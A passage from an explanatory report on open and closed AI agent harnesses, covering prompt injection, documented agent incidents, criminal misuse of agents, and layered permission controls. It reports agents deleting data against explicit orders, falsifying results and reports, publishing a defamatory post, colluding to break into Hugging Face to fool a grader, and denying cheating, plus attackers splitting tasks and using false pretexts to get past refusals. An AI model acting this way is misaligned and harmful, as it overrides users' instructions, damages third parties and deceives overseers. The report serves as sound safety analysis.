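Attackers made use of OpenClaw's public code. Cruz quotes someone who set up a decoy installation to see who would attack it. The first probes arrived within minutes. Some contained prompt injections, but the more skilled attackers ignored the model and sent commands directly to the gateway. Every command they tried matched a real function in the program, and the decoy's operator concluded that they had read the source code.

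Defenders used the same code. depthfirst's system found the one-click flaw by reading it, and Suwansathit and colleagues could compare the code before and after each fix to work out what had gone wrong. The 470 advisories are partly a result of this attention. Nobody outside the company can examine a closed agent's code in the same way, so OpenClaw's longer list of advisories doesn't show that it is less secure than a closed agent.

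Closed agents also have serious flaws. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a closed assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot send out private data from the user's files and messages without the user clicking on anything. Copilot had all three parts of Willison's combination, as the bakery's agent does.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so its customers had nothing to install, while OpenClaw's developers could only publish a new version and hope that people would use it. This difference comes from where the software runs, not from its licence. A closed harness on a user's own computer also needs updates, and a company that hosts an open harness can update all its customers at once.

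Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* concludes that OpenClaw and ChatGPT Agent, a closed product from OpenAI, face the same kinds of risk, including prompt injection. The main difference is that ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sending an email and refuses to make bank transfers, while OpenClaw lets its user remove such limits. By default, OpenClaw asks for approval before running dangerous commands, according to depthfirst, but the user can turn that setting off.

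An open licence makes limits like these hard to enforce because anyone can remove them from the code. But few of the people who exposed their gateways had edited any code. Most had changed a setting, chosen a weak password or followed an online video, which they could also have done with a closed program that offered the same options. ClawHub's loose rules for accepting new skills were also its operators' choice, and they could tighten them without changing OpenClaw's licence.

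## Agents that go beyond their instructions

An agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it and its user means no harm. Suppose the bakery owner tells OpenClaw to clear out old orders. She means last year's, but the agent deletes everything placed before today, including an order for a wedding cake due on Saturday. The mistake would have mattered less if she had let the agent archive orders but not delete them. She may have told it to ask before deleting anything, but a harness can lose that instruction when it shortens a long history. An agent can also meet a target without doing what its user wanted. If she asks it to reduce open complaints to zero, it can close them all without answering any.

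METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent overstepped its task and took steps to conceal this. The list can't show how often such incidents happen because it includes only known cases. Some of the best-known cases come with detailed first-hand accounts.

### A database deleted during a code freeze

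Replit is a commercial service where people build software by describing to an agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, used it to build an app without a programmer. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) follows his posts day by day. On 12 July he was delighted with a prototype built in a few hours. By 17 July he had spent more than $600 on top of his $25 monthly plan and called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that the agent had been hiding faults with invented data and reports, and then that it had deleted his database.

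According to SaaStr, Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeated the order many times in the chat. But the agent could still write to the database, and Lemkin hadn't realised that the test and live versions of the app shared it. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that erased the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

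The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. On 19 July he tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit had already written in its quick-start guide that a rollback reverses database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data, which he called "Unacceptable and should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin's own account is the source for how often and how clearly he ordered the freeze, including the eleven warnings he says he gave in capital letters. The widely repeated explanation that the agent "panicked" is weaker evidence, because it came from the agent when Lemkin questioned it. A model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible reason, which may not be the real one, and this model had also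 been wrong about the rollback.

Lemkin's freeze was only text in the model's context window, and the harness didn't enforce it. Replit responded by giving apps separate test and live databases and keeping the agent out of the live one by default. That would have prevented the deletion whatever the model did. Replit also began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change anything, though SaaStr doubts that this is a real freeze.

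An open harness can cause the same sort of accident. A few days after reading about Lemkin, the software writer Vanlightly came across a user who was just trying out Gemini CLI when it deleted his files.

### An instruction lost from a long history

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw to her email. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she had first tried the agent for weeks on a test inbox, where it worked well. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, but to do nothing until she told it to.

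The agent began removing emails without waiting. Willison describes the screenshots Yue posted. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again, in capitals. Meanwhile the agent was running commands to trash every email older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to rush to the computer it was running on. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

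Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the shortened history left out her instruction to wait. This is plausible, since compaction can lose such conditions, but it is her own interpretation, and no outsider has published a check of the agent's logs. She also told another user that she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one. "That's the part I haven't figured out yet," she wrote, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

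The lost instruction would explain why the agent started, but not why it kept going for several minutes while she objected. The screenshots don't show whether the model received her messages and carried on, or the harness held them back until the model had finished.

Weeks of success on the test inbox were poor evidence of how the agent would handle the real one, because the test inbox was too small to fill the context window. Yue could have avoided the problem by giving the agent permission to read her email but not to delete it. The harness or the email service would then have refused the delete commands even after the model had lost her instruction. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of OpenClaw, warns that small conceptual mistakes can turn into irreversible actions once a model has tools.

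### A public attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request with a small change to make the library run faster. Willison (2026) noted that the change was clearly AI-generated and that the account appeared to run on OpenClaw. Shambaugh closed the pull request because matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to vouch for any contribution.

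The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post of about 1,100 words with Shambaugh's name in the title. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. It later posted an apology but left the original post online and kept sending changes to other projects.

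Six days after the attack, someone came forward anonymously as the agent's operator. This person had set up OpenClaw to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and said they had supervised it very little. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared.

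The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, to defend free speech, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. The file contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared.

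The pull request and the blog posts were public, but who decided to write the attack is much less certain. The operator is anonymous, had good reason to play down their part, and released no logs. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person wrote it while posing as an agent at 5%. The strongest evidence that the agent acted without direction is 59 hours of unbroken activity, during which long, researched posts appeared faster than a person could have written them. These odds are the careful judgement of one person, who was also the target of the attack.

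The operator had sensibly run the agent in a sandbox with its own accounts, so it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. This didn't protect Shambaugh, because the operator had allowed the agent to publish blog posts. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. An open harness that works with any model makes such switching easy.

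About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its post but not his. He then found invented quotations attributed to him in an Ars Technica article about the affair, and the outlet admitted that AI had produced them. Similarly, after Wikipedia volunteers banned an agent from writing articles, it published several posts complaining about them, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*.

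### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must attack a practice program through one specified flaw and return a secret code as proof. Hundreds of these agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a real company whose site hosts AI models and data that people share.

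Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for another research group, Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined records of about 1,300 agents. In outline, the events were these:

1. **Impossible tasks:** ExploitGym's creators estimate that nobody can solve about 30% to 40% of its tasks in the required way. Agents with such tasks began looking for ways to cheat.
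2. **A message board:** OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but on 8 July some of them found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this board, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.
3. **A shortcut:** Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without attacking anything. Their reasoning assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they set about fooling it.
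4. **The attack:** On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that might reveal how the scoring worked. On 11 July they got into the company's servers, and about 700 agents took part.
5. **The end:** Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day.

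The attack was unnecessary even for cheating, because OpenAI's version of the benchmark never checked how an agent had obtained its code. The agents could have submitted the codes they had produced on the first night.

Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board. But among the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. They often recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. Their most common stated reason for taking part was to learn how to trick the scoring program, and many also treated the other agents as colleagues to help. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help the other agents.

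Many agents also tried to falsify the records of their work, and about 7% of the records contained tool calls with faked results. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The aim was almost always to deceive the scoring program. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of the worst examples, an agent gave an innocent description to a harmful change to Hugging Face's code.

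OpenAI ran these agents for its own tests. About 95% used an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the other 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public hosted model. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the filters that normally block hacking. The case is therefore not evidence that releasing harnesses or model weights is dangerous. But it shows how far a capable and very persistent model may go to score well, and an agent with a similar model could behave similarly whatever licence its harness had.

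The investigation has important limits. OpenAI set its dates and agreed with the investigators on seven questions to answer. OpenAI could also remove confidential material, although the investigators say they point out every omission important to their conclusions. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how much damage the break-in did. The records were so long that they had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. Those agents made mistakes and sometimes described bad behaviour too charitably. The main sequence of events is well supported because it appears in both the messages and the agents' records, but the finer percentages are estimates.

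### How often agents cheat in tests

The security company Gray Swan measures reward hacking, its term for cheating to complete ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, public since December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

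The rates range from under 1% to more than 60%. The table combines Gray Swan's own figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
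| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All six are hosted models. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst, but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse. The two Google models' results are almost as far apart as the best and worst in the test. How a developer trained a particular model evidently matters more than whether its weights are open.

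The heavy user described earlier gives an agent 440 jobs a month. At Gray Swan's rates, the agent would cheat on about four of them with GPT-6.2 Astra and 276 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The true numbers could be very different.

Gray Swan chose scenarios in which an agent can cheat, while many everyday jobs offer no tempting shortcut. The score is also an average, so the cheating may be concentrated in a few scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, but someone whose work resembled that one scenario would see a much higher rate. Some models also recognise that they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

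Instructions also make a large difference to how often agents cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises with three versions of the instructions and checked all 1,518 attempts for cheating. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Strict rules, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under stricter instructions, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure.

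The result also depends on how hard the testers look. Kouremetis notes that NIST, the US standards agency, had earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from a similar set of exercises. NIST warns that its figures cover only what its review tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks and found that all five cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked. Checking an agent's work only by asking the agent would therefore miss much of the cheating.

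Gray Swan's ranking is more useful than its exact percentages. A model that cheats in half its test runs is a poor choice for unsupervised work, and even one that cheats in 1% of them needs checking where a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Unwanted work for maintainers

Unlike an agent's user, the people who receive its output often did not choose to run it. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to review whatever strangers' agents send them.

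If a maintainer takes half an hour to review a pull request and half the requests are worth accepting, the maintainer spends an hour reviewing for each accepted change. If only one in 20 is worth accepting, that rises to ten hours, most of it spent on requests the maintainer rejects. In general, when a review takes *t* hours and a share *p* of contributions are good, each good contribution requires *t*/*p* hours of review. Agents increase this time when they add many poor contributions, even if they also add some good ones.

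Matplotlib's maintainers reported that a surge of poor contributions from coding agents made it hard to keep up with reviews. At first, people copied code from AI tools and pasted it in. In the two weeks after OpenClaw became popular, Shambaugh began to see agents that seemed to act entirely on their own. Even a fairly good contribution can waste a maintainer's effort. Shambaugh had set aside the task that MJ Rathbun took as practice for new programmers, and had spent longer describing it than he would have needed to do it himself. The maintainers later decided that the change was not worth making because the gain in speed depended too much on the machine.

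False reports of security flaws take up even more of maintainers' time, because a maintainer can't safely dismiss one without investigating it. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program that a vast number of devices use to transfer data. In July 2025 he estimated that about 20% of the security reports curl had received that year were worthless AI-generated text, and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a real flaw. Curl had been paying people who found real flaws, which gave others a reason to send in guesses, and it ended the payments in January 2026.

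Matplotlib's rule requires contributors to show that they understand their changes but lets them use whatever tools they like, so maintainers don't have to work out whether AI wrote the code. A contributor can still paste in an explanation that a model wrote, and a maintainer has to read enough to notice. The rule can also turn away good code, which was MJ Rathbun's complaint. But volunteers' time is better spent explaining mistakes to newcomers, who can learn from them and may become colleagues, than explaining them to unattended agents.

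Maintainers would face much of this burden even if every harness were closed. Claude Code, a closed harness, opens far more public pull requests than any other agent that Amplifying tracks, and anyone can paste a chatbot's answer into a bug report. OpenClaw made it easier to leave an agent running for days with nobody reading what it sends, but people like MJ Rathbun's operator chose to do so.

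## Deliberate misuse, and how much an open harness adds to it

Criminals and state-backed spies have used agents to break into companies and government agencies since at least mid-2025. The best-documented early attackers used Claude Code, a closed harness. By 2026 others were using harnesses that anyone could download, including some designed for hacking.

A developer deciding whether to publish a harness needs to consider its marginal risk, which is the extra harm people can do with it compared with the tools they already have. Suppose a skilled criminal needs ten days to write a harness and can then attack one company a day. Downloading a harness instead would raise the total over 100 days from 90 attacks to 100. A criminal who couldn't write one would go from no attacks to 100. But if both could use a closed harness just as well from the first day, the open one would add no attacks.

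Investigators usually estimate the effect of AI as a whole rather than that of the harness alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. High uplift can come entirely from the model, so it doesn't show how much harm an open harness added.

### Who can see and stop an attacker

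The table compares three ways to run an agent. In the last one, the model runs on the user's own computer.

| | Closed harness, hosted model | Open harness, hosted model | Open harness, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Claude Code with Claude | OpenClaw with Claude | TinyAgent with Gemma 4 |
| Who can see the activity | The model's provider | The model's provider | Only the user |
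| What can refuse a request | The model, the provider's filters and the harness | The model and the provider's filters, plus any checks the user leaves in the harness | The model, unless someone has retrained it to comply |
| Who can close the account | The provider | The provider | Nobody, as there is no account |
| Who can change the safeguards | The companies that make the harness and model, apart from settings they leave to the user | The user for the harness, the provider for the model | The user for both |

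Publishing a harness gives up much less control than publishing a model's weights. When an agent runs on a hosted model, the provider receives the agent's history whichever harness sends it, and can still refuse requests or close the account. Users can delete an open harness's permission checks, but those checks mainly protect the users' own computers.

The maker of a closed harness may not see how it is being used. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek and Qwen models in Claude Code for their tests, so an attacker could also use Claude Code without Anthropic's models.

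At the end of 2025, a few companies could see most mainstream agent use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of 30 prominent agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. But attackers can get around a provider's controls. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a China-linked group that used relay software to spread its requests over many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Closing one account does little to stop such a group, and each provider sees only part of the activity.

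Other attackers steal API keys, so their requests appear to come from a paying customer. In one case that Anthropic investigated, a political activist ran a hacking campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Account bans work less well against people who can keep finding new accounts, though replacing an account still takes time and money. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines don't need an account, so bans don't affect them.

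### Two attacks with Claude Code in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who stole data and threatened to release it unless the victims paid. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal used Claude Code with a CLAUDE.md instruction file that listed preferred attack methods and presented the work as authorised security testing.

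Claude Code scanned for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal get in, and chose which data to take. It then used the victims' financial records to suggest ransoms and drafted the notes, which demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier to recognise similar activity.

A month later Anthropic detected a more automated campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and achieved "a handful of successful intrusions".

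The group had built its own framework around Claude Code. The framework divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate agents. Each job looked legitimate alone, and the attackers told Claude they worked for security firms. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In a typical sequence, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also selected the targets and decided what data to keep.

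The scale of the activity eventually exposed the group, as the agents sent thousands of requests at several per second. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it found them. The agents had also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so their operators had to check the results.

Neither attacker needed an open harness, but most of the spies' hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs, which they connected to Claude Code through MCP.

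### Ready-made attack tools in 2026

Early in 2026 a much less skilled attacker reached far more systems. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group that broke into more than 600 devices protecting company networks in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. They used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools. They got in through weak passwords on login pages open to the internet, without needing to find new flaws.

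These attackers mostly failed against well-protected systems and moved on to easier ones. They could run the commands the AI gave them but couldn't work out what to do when one failed. Amazon found the campaign through a server where the attackers had left their tools, plans and stolen data unprotected. An investigator could find a similar server whichever model the attacker used.

Some attackers began using harnesses built for penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Google observed a suspected China-linked group using two such tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike kept a lasting record of the target's systems and chose which scanning program to run next. Strix used several agents to find and confirm weaknesses. Other groups experimented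 with OpenClaw on practice systems built to be vulnerable.

Anthropic's September report covers attacks that used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. Several attackers used public frameworks such as PentAGI or programs derived from them. One Russian-speaking criminal used an open-source testing platform whose agents searched live websites for weaknesses without supervision. The same criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The activist with the stolen keys also used a public framework and broke into at least 14 of 42 organisations connected with European politics.

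Other groups in the report built more of the system themselves:

- **Russian spies** used Claude Code skills to run much of their operation. When security software recognised their malware, agents changed and rebuilt it until it passed.
- **A Chinese-speaking group** that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. One of its automated programs found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month.
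- **A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters**, a criminal collective, collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all the work.

Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they aren't typical of misuse. It found that more automation did not always mean more harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

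Reports of automated attacks continued into the autumn. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes one by a financially motivated attacker. In October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised companies on defending against intruders who use ARTEX and similar agent frameworks. In November, Google announced that Russian-speaking hackers had used a system called exploit_agent in the first fully automated cyberattack. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) reports that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. A victim may therefore notice an attack even when no model provider is watching.

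### Why withholding a harness might achieve little

A basic harness takes only about a hundred lines of code, so an attacker who can program doesn't need a published one. Google describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware with its own small agent loop. It sends a description of the phone's screen to a hosted Gemini model, which replies with places to tap or swipe.

A capable model may also be able to improve a basic harness. Barbaste and colleagues cite an automated system that repeatedly revised a harness whose only tool at first was the command line. The revised harness scored 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified and also worked with other families of models. The experiment used ordinary programming tasks, but an attacker could try the same method on hacking tasks.

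Closed harnesses are also popular with attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 80% had misused Claude Code. The study shows that a closed licence did little to keep these attackers away, but it can't show whether attackers in general prefer closed harnesses, because the sample contains only people who used Anthropic's services.

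Attackers can also strengthen a closed harness with public add-ons. Google saw some attackers experimenting with a Claude Code skill based on more than 85,000 past software vulnerabilities. Withholding the harness's source code would not affect an add-on like this.

Defenders would lose something if developers withheld their harnesses, because a company can use the same testing tools to find weaknesses in its own network before a criminal does. AWS warns that security professionals use the open-source programs from the FortiGate campaign so widely that finding them on a network doesn't prove an attack. But the tools help only if somebody fixes the weaknesses they reveal. A small business that never tests its systems gains little from a public testing tool, while an attacker can use the tool against it immediately.

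### What a polished harness can add

A long attack needs more than a basic agent loop, because the attacker has to keep track of many computers and passwords, connect specialised tools, and recover when something fails. In 2025 a well-funded state group built a framework to do this. Anthropic wrote that by September 2026 public frameworks provided much of the same functionality "for anyone who downloads them". An activist or small-time criminal could use them to skip work that once took time and skill.

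This matters most for people like the FortiGate attackers, who were good at repeating simple attacks but poor at solving problems. A framework that tests its own findings and tries another approach after a failure might supply some of the skill they lacked. The framework wouldn't help much if the model couldn't find another approach.

Running many agents at once also changes which victims are worth attacking. Suppose an attack on a bakery costs a criminal $500 in labour and brings in $200 on average, so the criminal has no reason to try. If agents reduce the cost to $50, the attack makes an average profit of $150, and the criminal can repeat it against thousands of small businesses. Anthropic expects lower costs to make such attacks worthwhile. Only part of the saving comes from the harness, though, and closed harnesses can also run many agents.

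The most serious concern about open harnesses is that people can use them with models that nobody monitors. A provider can keep its most capable models away from attackers, at least for a time. The criminal who targeted AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. Anthropic found no hacking with its Fable or Mythos models in the period its September report covers. No provider can enforce such limits on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

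Even for deliberate misuse, the model weights matter more than the harness. Someone with a capable open-weight model can write a simple harness, use a public one, or connect the model to Claude Code. Without a capable model, even the best harness isn't enough to carry out a difficult attack.

In the cases above where investigators identified the model or its source, attackers used hosted models. This is weak evidence that open-weight models are safer, because much of the information comes from companies that can see only their own services. An attacker who runs a model on their own hardware wouldn't appear in Anthropic's account records, and investigators might never learn which model was involved.

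### Separating the harness from the model

There is little direct evidence on how much the harness contributes to misuse. A good experiment would give the same model the same hacking tasks in a basic harness and a polished one, with beginners and experts using each, but none of the misuse reports includes that comparison. Developers have published little that would help. Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30 agents in their index.

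The closest evidence comes from Guru and colleagues, who gave each banned account a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. Scores did not differ significantly between people who used only the chat website, only the API or only agentic coding tools. Someone would normally connect an open or home-made harness to Claude through the API, so this result gives no sign that such harnesses make attackers more dangerous.

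But this comparison could easily hide a real effect of the harness. API users may have written simple scripts instead of using a harness, and people choose the interface that suits their plans. And the score measures how concerned defenders should be, not whether an attack succeeded.

In the same study, however, the Chinese state-sponsored group received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 hacking techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the group's framework, which allowed Claude Code to link the stages of an attack with little human help. The framework probably did make the group more dangerous, but the group also had skilled people and plenty of resources, and one case isn't enough to separate their effects from the framework's.

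The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Better harnesses may have contributed, but models also improved over the same year. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain some of the rise.

Test results from outside security are mixed. Liu and Han found that changing the harness made little difference to most programming results, while two harness features nearly tripled one model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. A long break-in resembles the games in that the attacker has to explore an unfamiliar system and remember what worked, so the harness may matter more for hacking than for fixing a bug. But Claude Code already manages a long history, so an attacker doesn't need an open harness for that.

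On this evidence, withholding a general-purpose harness such as Codex would probably prevent little misuse. The case for caution is stronger for a harness designed to attack systems, especially if it offers beginners something they can't already get. Its developer could give it to known security testers first, much as Anthropic's verification programme lets defenders do some security work that the company otherwise restricts. The developer has to decide this before publishing the code, because withdrawing it later wouldn't remove copies people had already downloaded.

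## Who can limit what agents do

The user, the harness's developers, the model's provider, an employer and a government can each limit what an agent does. The table lists controls on the user's own computer first, followed by those further from it.

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Actions the user reads and refuses | Actions the user approves without reading | The user |
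| Command rules | Commands that match a forbidden pattern | The same action written another way | The user, or an employer that manages the settings |
| Automated reviewer | Many actions the user never asked for | Actions that resemble something the user allowed | The user or employer |
| Sandbox | Access to files and networks outside set limits | Damage inside those limits | The user or employer |
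| Separate accounts | Access to the user's other accounts | Misuse of whatever the agent's account can reach | The user |
| Registry screening | Known malware and some harmful instructions | Well-hidden attacks, and skills from elsewhere | The registry's operators |
| Provider's checks | Some harmful requests, and further use of closed accounts | Work done with other providers' models or downloaded ones | The provider |
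| Employer's settings | Forbidden actions on work computers | Personal computers and accounts | The employer's administrators |
| Law | Some unsafe commercial products | Most non-commercial code, and people beyond the law's reach | Legislators |

### Four layers in Codex

Suppose Codex has corrected the bakery's opening times and the model now asks to run a command. Barbaste and colleagues describe four layers that can stop it:

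1. **Command rules:** A settings file lists commands by their opening words and marks each as allowed, forbidden or in need of approval. A rule can allow "git status", which only reports changes, without covering "git push", which uploads them. Whoever writes the rule can add sample commands, and Codex tests the rule against them when it loads the file.
2. **Hooks:** Users can attach their own programs to fixed points in the loop. One that runs just before each tool call can block it.
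3. **Guardian:** When a command would need the user's approval, a separate model session can review it first, using a written policy and a shortened record of the job. If this reviewer takes too long or gives a garbled answer, Codex treats the answer as no.
4. **Sandbox:** The operating system prevents the command from writing outside certain folders or using the network, unless the settings allow it. Even inside a folder the agent may change, Codex protects the project's history and Codex's own settings.

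The sandbox doesn't depend on anyone judging the command correctly. Suppose a script called "update-prices" also deletes the owner's photographs. A rule that checks only the script's name won't prevent this, but the sandbox will block the deletion if the photographs are outside the folder the agent can edit. The sandbox won't stop the script from putting the wrong price on every page of the website, because the agent has to be able to edit those pages.

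Few of the eleven harnesses in the study have a comparable sandbox. Gemini CLI also has one for three operating systems, and Claude Code has one that users must switch on. Mistral Vibe, OpenCode and Aider have none. Barbaste and colleagues also classify OpenClaw as having no sandbox, but it can run commands in Docker, a common tool for isolating programs. Akhond and colleagues cite a security flaw in that feature.

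Pi's developers left out a sandbox on purpose. They argue that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary", and they let users add a stronger one. On the user's own machine, Hermes always refuses twelve kinds of catastrophic command, such as erasing a disk, even if the user has turned off approvals. It locks the approval setting when it starts, so a malicious skill can't change it during a job.

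### How often people read the prompts

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove they are careless, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of all requests.

An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working on a practice project, so they may have been less careful than the bakery owner would be with her own files. But that doesn't explain why they became less careful as the session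 went on, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode.

Others write rules that allow too much. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, but even in the second case, about 24% of users had a rule that allowed almost anything.

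OpenCode tries to keep "always allow" rules narrow. If a user chooses to always allow a "git commit" command, OpenCode allows later commands that begin with "git commit", but not every "git" command.

### Letting a second model approve

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for its main subscription plans. In this mode a second model, the classifier, handles most of the approvals that the user would otherwise give.

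Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the harness lets the agent read files and edit the project without a check, but sends riskier actions to a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier tool calls. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad command, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and the classifier then reconsiders anything that check blocks. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

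Auto mode's classifier should treat a vague request as permission for very little. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. Auto mode would block that. The same rule should keep an agent from deleting a wedding cake order when a bakery owner asks it to clear out old orders.

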